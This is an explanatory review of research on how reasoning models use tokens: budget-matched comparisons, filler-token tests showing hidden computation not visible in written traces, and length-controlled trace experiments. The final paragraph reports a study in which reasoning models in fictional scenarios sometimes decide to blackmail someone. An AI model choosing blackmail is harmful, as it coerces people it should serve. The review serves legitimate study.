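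The limit was also only a cap. On one of the two datasets, with 1,000 tokens allowed, the single agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash used between 217 and 286 thinking tokens on average, depending on which of the two systems answered correctly. The sequential system used between 483 and 565. Tran and Kiela warn that their token counts for Gemini are approximate, but a twofold difference is hard to dismiss. It strengthens their result where the single agent won, because it won with fewer tokens, but makes the comparison less convincing where it lost. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% on the same dataset and the single agent 41.9%. The single agent reached 45.5% when the prompt told it to analyse the question's ambiguities before answering, so an instruction meant to make it use more of its budget removed most of debate's apparent advantage.

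Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect one agent to do better than several. The messages that agents exchange derive from the original context, so they can't contain more information about the answer than the context did. The argument is valid for an ideal reader who extracts everything the context contains, which real models don't do. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that a model with limited computation can improve by working longer on information it already has, and exchanging messages is one way to do that.

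Tran and Kiela's own experiments support this qualification. Using one model with a fixed limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, they replaced some of the tokens in the context with random ones. The single agent was still ahead when 30% were replaced, but the sequential design was clearly better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences to the context didn't put the sequential design ahead. The single agent's advantage therefore depends on whether it can use the context well.

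### Reasoning models with their thinking skipped

Comparing methods at equal budgets can also show whether a reasoning model needs its long trace. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) used a 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The model normally writes a long exploratory passage before its solution. They filled in that passage with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking," and the model went straight to its solution.

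They then used budget forcing to hold both versions to similar token totals. At 700 tokens, the version that skipped its thinking scored 51.3% on AMC 2023, a set of mathematics competition problems, and the ordinary version scored 28.9%. At around 3,500 tokens, the ordinary version was generally ahead when each had a single attempt.

Much of the difference at 700 tokens probably comes from where the limit was set. The ordinary version explores before it writes a solution, so the software would often have had to interrupt it and force an answer from unfinished work. The result is useful to someone limited to 700 tokens, but it doesn't show that exploration is useless when the model has enough tokens to finish. Results on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, support this explanation. Skipping the thinking saved few tokens there, and the ordinary version did better even at low budgets.

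The comparison changes when a model gets several attempts. Ma and colleagues report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and at equal token use the version without thinking scored higher once k reached 2. Pass@k assumes that something can recognise the right attempt. This holds in formal theorem proving, where a program can check each proof, and there parallel attempts without thinking beat the version with thinking while using a quarter of the tokens. In ordinary use a model has to choose among its attempts, so pass@k overstates the usefulness of a method that produces one right answer among many wrong ones.

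Difficulty also matters, as *AdaptThink* (2025) found notable benefits from thinking only on challenging problems. The paper describes a way to train a model to choose when to think. Its comparison and that of Ma and colleagues test the exploratory thinking passage, not written reasoning as a whole, because a model that skips this passage still writes out a step-by-step solution.

### Puzzles, output limits and impossible items

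*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without thinking across a range of difficulty. On MATH-500, a sample of school competition problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models without thinking did about as well on pass@k as their thinking counterparts with the same token budget. The thinking models were ahead on the AIME 2024 competition and further ahead on AIME 2025. Their lead may have grown because the newer problems required more reasoning, or because fewer of them had leaked into the training data. Human contestants did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which points towards leakage.

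To avoid that ambiguity, the researchers used four puzzles whose size they could vary. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At equal token budgets, the models without thinking did as well or better on small puzzles, the thinking models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. The thinking models' advantage on medium puzzles therefore can't come from the total number of tokens. It could come from longer serial computation or, in DeepSeek's case, from training, since its thinking and non-thinking models share a design but were trained differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a cleaner comparison because the same model can run with thinking on or off.

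Shojaee and colleagues interpreted the collapse on large puzzles as a limit on the models' reasoning, partly because the models wrote less as the puzzles neared the size at which they failed, although they had tokens to spare. Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiment itself had produced much of the failure. A Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 disks need about 82,000, which is over the 64,000-token limit. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. There is no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, but the graders still marked models wrong on those puzzles.

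Lawsen also had models write a short program to solve the 15-disk puzzle, and reports very high accuracy in a few trials. This shows that the models could express the method, but not that they could carry it out for thousands of moves. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs probably appear in the training data. In their experiments, putting the algorithm in the prompt didn't prevent the collapse.

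Their revised paper drops Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. The models' accuracy still collapsed on the remaining puzzles. Solving Hanoi with eight disks takes 255 moves, or roughly 2,600 tokens, and the first error came at around move 40. Lawsen accepts that the failures begin well below the token limit and suggests that models cut long move lists short even when they have tokens left, but that wouldn't explain an illegal move so early in the list.

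Later tests separated these explanations further. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens and found that no model reached it. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still struggled with about eight disks or more. Puzzle size alone was a poor measure of difficulty on River Crossing puzzles that had a solution, where the same model handled 100 pairs with a boat for four but often failed with five pairs and a boat for three.

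A small error rate per token may account for much of the Hanoi collapse. If each token has a 99.9% chance of being right, a list of 2,550 tokens has about an 8% chance of containing no errors. At 99.99% per token, that chance is about 77%. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fits a model of accumulating errors to a version of the puzzle with shuffled disk labels, and concludes that the collapse doesn't reflect a failure of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues had tried to rule out a related explanation, unlucky sampling, by running DeepSeek-R1 with no randomness in its choice of tokens, and it still collapsed. But even without that randomness, the model's predictions can still be slightly wrong at each step.

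The output limit can therefore explain failures above 12 disks, and the impossible items can explain failures at six or more pairs, but neither explains failures at eight disks. These findings all concern models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may fail at a different point or for a different reason. With any model, an evaluator still has to check that every item has a solution and that the reasoning and answer together fit within the budget.

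### Two benchmarks from 2026

On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, the same model got two very different scores on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, for the Standard harness, the software that connects the model to the games and lets it carry forward notes of its choosing. With the Provider Adapter, which preserves hidden reasoning and compresses conversations, the model scored 99.9% at a cost of $19,000. Because the higher-scoring run cost less, the 37-point difference came from the harness rather than from extra spending.

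Another run suggests that preserved reasoning may not be the main factor. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% through the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". If the model produced no hidden reasoning at that setting, the adapter had little to preserve. Switching on each feature in a separate run would show which one matters most.

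Models need to be compared on the same harness. TNW found that news coverage, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. OpenAI had already attributed a threefold increase in Sol's score to two harness changes, retained reasoning and condensed conversations (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

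*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, fixes the budget in advance. It contains 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It gets one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time (Epoch AI, 2026). Astra solved two problems (3%).

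By the end of October, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems. Epoch AI lists solutions from its official runs separately, because a solution found after several attempts or with human help can't be compared with one found under the fixed limits. The official score shows what a model can do alone for $300 at its provider's prices, but the model might solve more problems with more money or a second attempt. With so few solutions, a difference of one or two problems between models could easily be due to chance.

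### What equal budgets leave open

If a written trace beats every alternative that uses the same number of tokens, generic compute (B) can't fully explain the gain, at least when compute is measured in tokens. The model may have used what the sentences said (S), or writing them may have led its hidden states along a better path (Z) that had little to do with their meaning. Both explanations predict the same scores. Serial computation may also explain part of the gain, unless the experimenter has matched the length of the longest trace.

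A gain that disappears at equal budgets is just as hard to interpret. In most of these comparisons the baseline is a vote over written traces, so the new method is being compared with more ordinary reasoning text. When debate fails to beat a vote, the result shows that exchanging messages was no better than sampling more independent traces, but not that the model would have done as well with the same number of meaningless tokens.

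## Can extra tokens help when they say nothing?

The filler-token test replaces a model's written trace with tokens unrelated to the question. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) used questions such as "What is the age at which Søren Kierkegaard died plus 96?" Kierkegaard died at 42, so the answer is 138. In one version of the prompt, a row of dots separates the question from the word "Answer:", and the model must give the number at once. If the model gets more questions right with the dots than without them, the dots' meaning can't be the reason, because every question has the same dots.

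The full test puts the same questions to the same model in three ways:

1. **Direct answer.** The model sees the question and must answer immediately.
2. **Filler.** The evaluator adds a fixed sequence of tokens after the question, followed by "Answer:", so that the model has no opportunity to write any reasoning.
3. **Written trace.** The model reasons in words and then answers.

The share of the trace's gain that filler recovers is

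(filler accuracy − direct accuracy) / (trace accuracy − direct accuracy)

If the filler is as long as the trace, a share near 1 suggests that the model didn't need useful words on that task. A share near 0 is harder to interpret, because more computation might not help with the problem, or the model might be unable to use computation at those positions.

One hundred extra tokens require about 7.4 trillion operations in DeepSeek V3, whether they are dots or sentences, by the rule of thumb of two operations per active parameter per token. The dots take much less time because the model can process them in parallel, like the rest of the prompt.

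### More room, but no more steps

Filler tokens give the model more positions at which to compute, but they don't lengthen the chain of steps behind the answer. In the hypothetical 60-layer model from the first section, a 30-token trace raised the limit on serial steps from 60 to 1,860. Thirty filler dots leave the limit at 60, because any path from the question to the answer can go through at most 60 layers, however many dots it passes through.

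Computer scientists describe the limit with a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem belongs to TC⁰ if circuits of simple logic gates can solve it with a fixed number of layers, however long the input gets, and a total number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and the circuits can use majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. TC⁰ therefore contains problems that divide into many small pieces that can be computed in parallel. Tracking five cups through a long series of swaps is believed to lie outside TC⁰, as is deciding whether a route connects two points in a network.

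A transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in TC⁰. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) explains that filler tokens don't change this if their number grows at most polynomially with input length, because they make the equivalent circuit wider but no deeper. A long enough written trace does let a transformer solve problems outside TC⁰.

Filler can still help within TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that transformers with enough filler can solve every problem in the class, a question Pfau and colleagues had left open. In their construction, each filler token handles one combination of input positions, so n² tokens cover every pair among n items and n³ cover every triple. The proof uses a slightly idealised form of attention. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026),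 the type of attention and the width of the model make little difference, but numerical precision matters. If precision stays constant as inputs get longer, the model can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits lack majority gates.

These theorems concern what some setting of the weights could compute as inputs grow. They rule out filler as a general substitute for a long chain of dependent steps. They don't predict whether dots will help a particular model add 96 to someone's age at death, which takes very few steps.

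### Learning to use the room

Pfau and colleagues tested whether a small model could learn to use filler. Their 3SUM task is to determine whether any three digit strings in a list add up to a multiple of 10 in every column. For the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because the last three add up to 10 in both columns. At each filler dot, the model can add one pair of strings in one layer and, in the next layer, check for a third string that completes the sum. The task suits filler because the check for one pair doesn't depend on the result for another.

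The model was a four-layer Llama with 34 million parameters, trained from scratch on 10 million examples. Half of the examples contained filler dots, and the other half contained the written sums of all the pairs. On lists of 12 strings, the model scored 100% with dots. A model trained only on direct answers, for five times as many steps, scored 66%, which is close to guessing. On a second task, counting matching pairs in disguised input, the best runs reached 78.7% with direct answers, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with a written trace. Filler recovered about 91% of the trace's gain over direct answers.

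The models needed the written pair sums in their training data to learn to use filler. Models trained on dots alone scored about 71% on lists of 14 strings, no better than models that answered directly. Pfau and colleagues also tried training on worked solutions in which later steps depended on the results of earlier ones, as they usually do when people reason. In eight of nine runs, the model didn't learn to use filler from these. They concluded that language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, but expected the ability to emerge if ordinary text contained enough reasoning whose steps could be done in parallel.

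*Thinking Without Words* (2026) cites work by Goyal and colleagues in which training models with a special "pause" token improved their reasoning. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary of that work, the gains came when the pause tokens were present from pretraining onwards, and adding them only during fine-tuning gave mixed results. A filler test on an ordinary model therefore jointly measures whether extra tokens could help with the task and whether the model has learned to use them.

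### From no effect to a measurable one

For several years, filler tokens didn't help large language models. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced the written traces of a 175-billion-parameter model with strings of ellipses on eight multiple-choice tasks. They tried strings up to the length of the longest of 100 sampled traces. Accuracy didn't rise on any task and fell slightly on some, so they concluded that extra compute alone doesn't explain the benefit of written reasoning.

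Written traces added less than 5 percentage points on six of the eight tasks and lowered accuracy on another, so there was almost no gain for filler to recover. AQuA, a set of algebra problems, was a better test because the trace raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, but the filler ellipses didn't help.

The null result no longer holds for recent models. Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) reports that models released before 2024 couldn't use filler, but that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics from 45% to 51% with no written reasoning. A follow-up post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that filler counting from 1 to 300 greatly improved the most capable models' scores on questions that link two or three facts. Repeating the problem several times worked about as well, but a repeated question isn't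 empty text, so it makes a poor neutral control.

Smaller models can show gains too. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), adding spaces, dashes, full stops and similar tokens raised some open models' scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks by up to 12.4 points. Part of that 12.4-point gain may be luck, because it is the largest of many comparisons and the best token and number of tokens differed between models. Padding tokens, one of the six types tested, severely lowered accuracy in all but one model when the prompt contained more than 64 of them.

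### What the dots contain

Brauer and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that a model can work on a question at filler positions. They studied two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four kinds of question:

- **One-fact addition**, such as the question about Kierkegaard. The researchers kept only facts that the model could state correctly at least three times out of four when asked directly.
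- **Two-fact addition**, such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon.
- **Letter position**, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana.
- **Systems of equations**, where every number is in the prompt. In one example, the model has to double 50, subtract 21, double the result and subtract 29 to get 129. Irrelevant variables make it harder to find the right chain.

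| Task | Model | Direct answer | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Two-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2 | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| Letter position | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Letter position | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| Systems of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| Systems of equations (easier version) | Kimi K2 | 18.4% | 36.4% |

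Dots, counting and the alphabet gave similar gains on one-fact addition, but scores were about 10 points lower when the counting and alphabet sequences were scrambled. The gain generally grew with filler length, then levelled off, and shrank at very long lengths. On two-fact addition, counting filler corrected DeepSeek's wrong answers on 135 of the 1,500 questions (9%). The net gain was much smaller, so the filler must also have turned a fair number of right answers into wrong ones.

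Filler placed before the question had no effect, so the gain didn't come simply from a longer prompt. These models process tokens from left to right, so the hidden states at a dot before the question can't contain information about the question. The gain also isn't universal among large models. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on letter position, from 43% to 47%, but not on addition.

Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, also benefited from filler when the researchers suppressed its written reasoning, and its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 31% to 46%. A model can also benefit from filler it writes itself. When the researchers told Kimi K2.5 to write its own, it complied in 71% of attempts, and its accuracy in those attempts rose from 28.7% to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

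Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the filler positions held. This method passes a hidden state from partway up the network through the model's output step, which shows the tokens the model would most likely output if it stopped there. In two-fact addition, the first number appeared most strongly at the first few dots and the second number at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

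The same tool shows how filler differs from a written trace. When the model answered a system of equations directly, the intermediate values appeared at successively deeper layers, all at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order of depth but were spread across the dots. In a written trace, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This fits the theory, since the dots add positions and only the trace starts again from the first layer. The comparison comes from a visual summary of 500 examples per condition on a single task, and Brauer and colleagues don't claim that it proves the two procedures are different algorithms.

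A tool may be able to read a value from a hidden state even if that value doesn't affect the answer. The transplant experiments tested whether what is stored at the filler positions does affect it. Later positions in a prompt read from the key–value cache, so Brauer and colleagues copied the cache entries at the filler positions from one run, the donor, into another, the target. For example, the target question might ask for Kierkegaard's age at death (42) plus 96, which is 138, and the donor question for Elizabeth I's (69) plus 96, which is 165. If the dots held nothing specific to the question, the transplant would make no difference. But in 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the next token in the target run.

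The target model gave the donor's answer outright in 13% of pairs. Complete swaps may have been rare because the model could still read the original question in the prompt. On systems of equations, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th place. The transplant changed the model's answer 34.7% of the time, but the model gave the donor's answer in only 6.4% of pairs.

A finer version of the test showed that the effect depends on which positions are transplanted. In two-fact addition with 50 dots, when the two questions differed in the first number, transplanting the whole filler region moved the donor's answer up by 70 places. Transplanting just the 12 positions where the logit lens had found that number moved it up by 65 places. Transplanting the other 41 positions moved it up by 12 places and never produced a swap.

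Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the intermediate values without knowing them in advance. They applied the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the network, subtracted what was common to all the examples, and ranked the remaining tokens. On questions the model had answered correctly, the intermediate values were among the top two tokens in 35% to 85% of cases, depending on the task and model. A separate language model that saw the top 50 tokens, but not the question, identified the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases. Given another question's list, it succeeded about 1% of the time.

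Part of that success came from clues in the list. For DeepSeek's two-fact additions, removing every non-number token cut the second model's success from 82.3% to 36.4%, because it could no longer use the names of elements to identify atomic numbers. The researchers also chose tasks whose intermediate values are easy to name, and the logit lens might miss a plan or judgement that no single token expresses.

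### How fragile the gain is

A larger comparison found gains in many models, but the pattern was much less regular. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models and 17 types of filler, including counting, the digits of pi, animal names and placeholder Latin. The tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers, evaluating nested arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, and counting the variables in a piece of code. Every setting within a task used the same 1,000 problems, so the comparisons are paired.

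The reported gains reach 13 percentage points. The table shows results for seven of the models with filler that counts from 1 to 100, about 200 tokens. The prompts contained ten solved examples.

| Model | Arithmetic: direct answer | Arithmetic: filler | Multiplication: direct answer | Multiplication: filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
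| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Baherwani and colleagues describe their error margins as 95% confidence intervals, but most of the printed margins match a single standard error. For example, they give Opus 4.5's score of 71.8% on 1,000 problems a margin of 1.4 points, which is one standard error. The 95% intervals would be about twice as wide. A 10-point gain is still clear, but a change of 2 or 3 points means little without a paired analysis.

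The most striking result, Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic with filler, is also the least reliable. Its provider doesn't let evaluators write the start of the model's answer, so the researchers couldn't stop it from reasoning in words. They discarded the responses in which it did, which probably came from the harder problems. Results from Opus 4.5 suggest that discarding responses can inflate accuracy by nearly as much as filler raises it. When the researchers let Opus 4.5 write its own counting filler, it also reasoned in words in about 61% of responses, and the remaining responses scored 67.4%. When they supplied the beginning of the answer, it almost never reasoned in words, and it scored 57% to 58%.

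Changing the examples in the prompt can reverse the ranking of fillers. Without examples, random numbers and the digits of pi hurt Qwen3-235B's multiplication. With ten examples that contained the same kind of filler, they were among the most helpful types, and the types that had helped without examples did worst. At one filler length, 13 of the 17 types lowered accuracy without examples, and all 17 raised it with ten. An evaluator who tried one filler with one prompt could have concluded either that the model benefits from filler or that it doesn't.

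Some fillers changed the form of the answer. With ten examples and no filler, Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems. Fibonacci numbers raised this by 1.5 points, but animal names, fruits, colours and the NATO alphabet cut it to almost zero. With those fillers, the model abandoned the short answer format and produced very long outputs, so the failures don't show that it had become worse at multiplication. The researchers ran this copy of the model themselves. Through a commercial service, the same model scored 99.3% without filler, and that 8.7-point difference is larger than most of the filler gains in the study.

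Here too, filler helped mainly when it followed the question. On multiplication, repeating the word "pause" after the question raised Opus 4.5's score by 8.9 points, but putting the same words before the question added only 1.6. Removing the instruction that mentioned filler made no difference, so the model wasn't just responding to a hint to take its time.

To look for a mechanism, Baherwani and colleagues studied Qwen3-235B on variable counting, where animal names as filler helped much more than Fibonacci numbers. They copied hidden states from runs with animal names into runs with Fibonacci numbers. Copying at any of the layers they tested up to layer 30 recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy, while copying at layer 70 or above recovered none. This is limited evidence about where the useful computation takes place, because copying at the very bottom of the network is close to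 swapping the words and should recover most of the difference in any case. By layer 70, the information needed from the filler has probably already reached the position that produces the answer.

A probe gave more direct evidence that the choice of filler affects the information in the network's hidden states. Trained on the average hidden state across the filler, it predicted the correct answer 70.0% of the time at layer 75 with animal names and 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers. The researchers point out that the model may not use everything a probe can find.

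Results on multiplication without examples pose the biggest problem for using filler as a compute control. Counting filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. Separate runs with a lower baseline showed the same pattern, with 41.8% for direct answers, 47.2% with ordinary filler and 48.8% with blocked filler. The blocked positions had no access to the question, so they couldn't have done any computation on it. The researchers suggest that the gain may come from changes in how attention is spread or in the position of the answer.

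This is compatible with the transplant results, because the models and tasks were different. In Brauer and colleagues' experiments, information about the particular question passed through the dots and affected the answer, whereas at least some of Qwen's gain in multiplication didn't require it. Blocking the filler in one-fact addition and transplanting it between multiplication problems would help show whether the models or the tasks account for the difference.

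### Filler as a control condition

Filler of the same length as a reasoning trace has the same number of tokens and requires nearly the same amount of arithmetic, but it allows fewer serial steps. If the model scores higher with the trace, the reason may be the trace's content or the longer chain of computation it allows. The model may also be poor at using filler, as the 34-million-parameter model was without the right training. If the model scores as high with filler as with the trace, that is much stronger evidence that it didn't need the words, provided the evaluator has ruled out effects of format and position.

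A benchmark that uses filler should therefore run several versions of it:

- **Several types and lengths**, including dots, counting and ordinary words, up to the length of the model's own traces. The evaluator should measure length in the model's own tokens, since a number from the counting sequence can take two. If the report gives only the best type, the evaluator should choose it on separate questions.
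- **Prompts with and without solved examples.** When examples are present, the direct-answer condition should use the same ones without filler.
- **Filler before the question**, which keeps the prompt equally long but can't hold anything about the question.
- **Scrambled filler**, with the same tokens in a different order, to show how far the gain depends on a familiar sequence.
- **Blocked filler**, for models with public weights. The filler stays between the question and the answer but can't attend to the question. Filler before the question doesn't replace this test, because it also changes the distance between question and answer.
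- **Transplanted filler**, again for models with public weights. If filler from a different question moves the answer towards that question's answer, the filler positions carry information that the model uses.
- **Problems that need more or fewer dependent steps.** Filler should be of less and less use as the necessary chain outgrows the number of layers, while a written trace can continue to help.

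The evaluator should also report how often the model broke the answer format or reasoned in words despite the instructions, and give accuracy both for all questions and for only the responses that complied. If a provider doesn't let evaluators supply the start of the answer, the result is too uncertain to serve as a compute control.

Even with all these versions, replacing a trace with dots removes more than its meaning. It also removes grammar, variety and any result the model might have written down and reused. A closer comparison keeps most of the trace and changes only some of its words.

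## Does the content of a written trace matter when its length is held fixed?

In ordinary samples, a model's longer traces can be right less often than its shorter ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if extra words helped by themselves. Wang and Reid found a correlation of −0.252 between length and accuracy for Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. This correlation alone doesn't show that the model was "overthinking" or that the extra words did harm.

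Models write longer traces on problems that are hard for them, which confounds comparisons of accuracy between short and long traces. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. On the easy questions it writes 80 short traces, of which 90% are right, and 20 long ones, of which 95% are right. On the hard questions it writes 20 short traces, of which 40% are right, and 80 long ones, of which 50% are right. The long traces do better on both kinds of question, yet overall 80% of the short traces are right and only 59% of the long ones. Comparing several traces for the same question removes only part of this confound, because a longer trace may be one in which the model got stuck.

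### Short and long traces that follow one plan

Wang and Reid therefore compared traces that took the same approach. They sampled each of 25 models many times on the same question and looked for pairs of traces from the same model in which one was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. A separate language model judged whether the two traces followed the same plan, with the numbers hidden so that it couldn't rely on the results. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, made the same judgment on 6,065 pairs.

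The table shows the accuracy of the long traces minus that of the short ones on MATH-500, in percentage points, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Models | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled models | +1.9 (+1.0 to +2.7) | +3.2 (+2.2 to +4.3) |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 (−1.6 to +2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

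The extra length made almost no difference for the independently trained models. The distilled models, which DeepSeek trained on traces from its much larger R1, gained a little. Other developers' models with the same base, teacher and recipe did not, so Wang and Reid attribute the gain to something specific to DeepSeek's released weights. They also say that changing the judge only sharpened their result, which is true of the reasoning models, but the estimate for the third group went from about zero to a loss of 2.4 points. On GSM8K, some models without reasoning training did better with longer traces, and Mistral-7B gained 7.9 points.

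A language model labelled what the extra tokens did, without knowing which trace had reached the right answer. Restating or elaborating on a step was no more common when the long trace was right than when it was wrong. Checking, such as putting a solution back into the equation, was more common when the long trace was right, for both the distilled and the independently trained models. This is a correlation. The checks may have corrected wrong answers, or the models may have checked more when their work was already going well.

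Longer reasoning can also help a model replace a bad plan with a better one, but the pairing excludes those cases. The near-zero difference therefore applies to longer versions of the same approach, not to larger thinking budgets in general.

### One solution written twice

In their second experiment, Wang and Reid kept the calculation the same and changed the prose around it. In one example, someone has 6 toys, buys 8 more, gives away 5 and then doubles what is left. The model's original trace contains the steps 6 + 8 = 14, 14 − 5 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18.

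A concise rewrite lists only the three equations. A verbose rewrite describes the same steps in sentences: there are six toys at first, eight more make fourteen, giving five away leaves nine, and the last step doubles the nine. Both have the same operations in the same order, with the same intermediate values. Wang and Reid represent this shared structure as a graph, with a point for each calculation and an arrow from each result to the step that uses it.

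Before the test, they masked every number in the rewrite so that the model couldn't copy the answer. The model saw the original question with its numbers, the masked rewrite and the words "The answer is", and had to answer immediately. The concise version kept only the symbols for adding, subtracting and multiplying between the placeholders. The verbose version still mentioned toys that someone acquired, gave away and doubled. Both versions had the same graph, but the verbose one offered more clues about which number belonged where.

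The experiment covered 32 combinations of four models and eight benchmarks. A language-model judge and a classifier based partly on the graph each checked for equivalence, but the classifier worked only on the 20 combinations that involved mathematics. Verbose rewrites did better in 25 of the 32 combinations under at least one check, typically by 1 to 4 points when the judge made the selection.

The figure of 25 is only about 4 more than chance would produce if verbosity had no effect and the two checks gave independent results. The stricter count is better evidence, because 12 of the 20 mathematical combinations were positive under both checks, compared with 5 expected by chance. The checks aren't really independent, which brings the chance figure closer to half of the total in each case. There were also large exceptions. On a coin-flip tracking task, verbosity raised one Qwen3 model's accuracy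 by 16.4 points and lowered another's by 20.6.

### Masked numbers and padded text

Verbose text seems to help for reasons beyond repeating more numbers for the model to copy. When Wang and Reid left the numbers visible, verbosity usually helped more in rewrites that didn't contain the answer. Under what they call maximum redaction, which they ran on four sets of arithmetic problems, the benefit grew to 3.24 times its original size in the median case. For Qwen3-4B on SVAMP, a set of short word problems, it rose from 0.5 to 22.6 points.

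They conclude that the structure of the prose matters more than the numbers in it. But masking removes nearly everything from a list of equations and much less from a paragraph, so the two versions no longer contain the same information. They also describe both masking procedures as replacing every number with a placeholder, so it is unclear what made the second more severe. In the second run, the sample was smaller and the model chose tokens more randomly, and either could have affected the size of the gain.

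A separate experiment in the same paper comes closer to holding length fixed. Wang and Reid rewrote the correct solutions to GSM8K problems at several lengths, always stopping before the final step. The shortest version had about 19 words and a longer one about 139. As a control, they padded the 19-word version to about 119 words with fluent text that contained no reasoning.

Across six models, the padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. The 139-word version was more accurate than the padded one on every model, by 2.1 to 24.7 points. The two were similar in length, so the difference came mostly from the content of the additional words. For Mistral-7B, padding recovered 4.9 of the 29.6 points gained from verbosity, or about a sixth, although Wang and Reid say that padding recovered none of the gain.

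Most of the improvement came from the first 19 words. They raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over a direct answer, partly because they gave the model correct intermediate results it would otherwise have had to work out. Replacing one correct step with a wrong one lowered accuracy by 5 to 20 points. In another test, Wang and Reid cut a model's own 300-word traces to about 27 words and found no detectable loss of accuracy on 300 problems, although a sample of that size could miss a loss of a few points.

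### Text the model would not have written

Supplied rewrites can be unfamiliar to the model that has to read them, a weakness that the same-plan pairs avoid. Wang and Reid showed this in a pilot test that used speculative decoding to check whether a model would have produced the verbose rewrites itself. The test rejected the first token of all 335 rewrites, even when the same model had written them in response to a different prompt. The first token is, however, a crude measure of familiarity.

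Text inserted from outside a trace can have less influence than its meaning would suggest. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied fictional scenarios in which reasoning models sometimes decide to blackmail someone. They tried to change the decision by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised an ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or taken from another trace had little effect on average. The researchers also resampled the model's next sentence many times and kept the versions that expressed the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and some kinds stopped the blackmail entirely.

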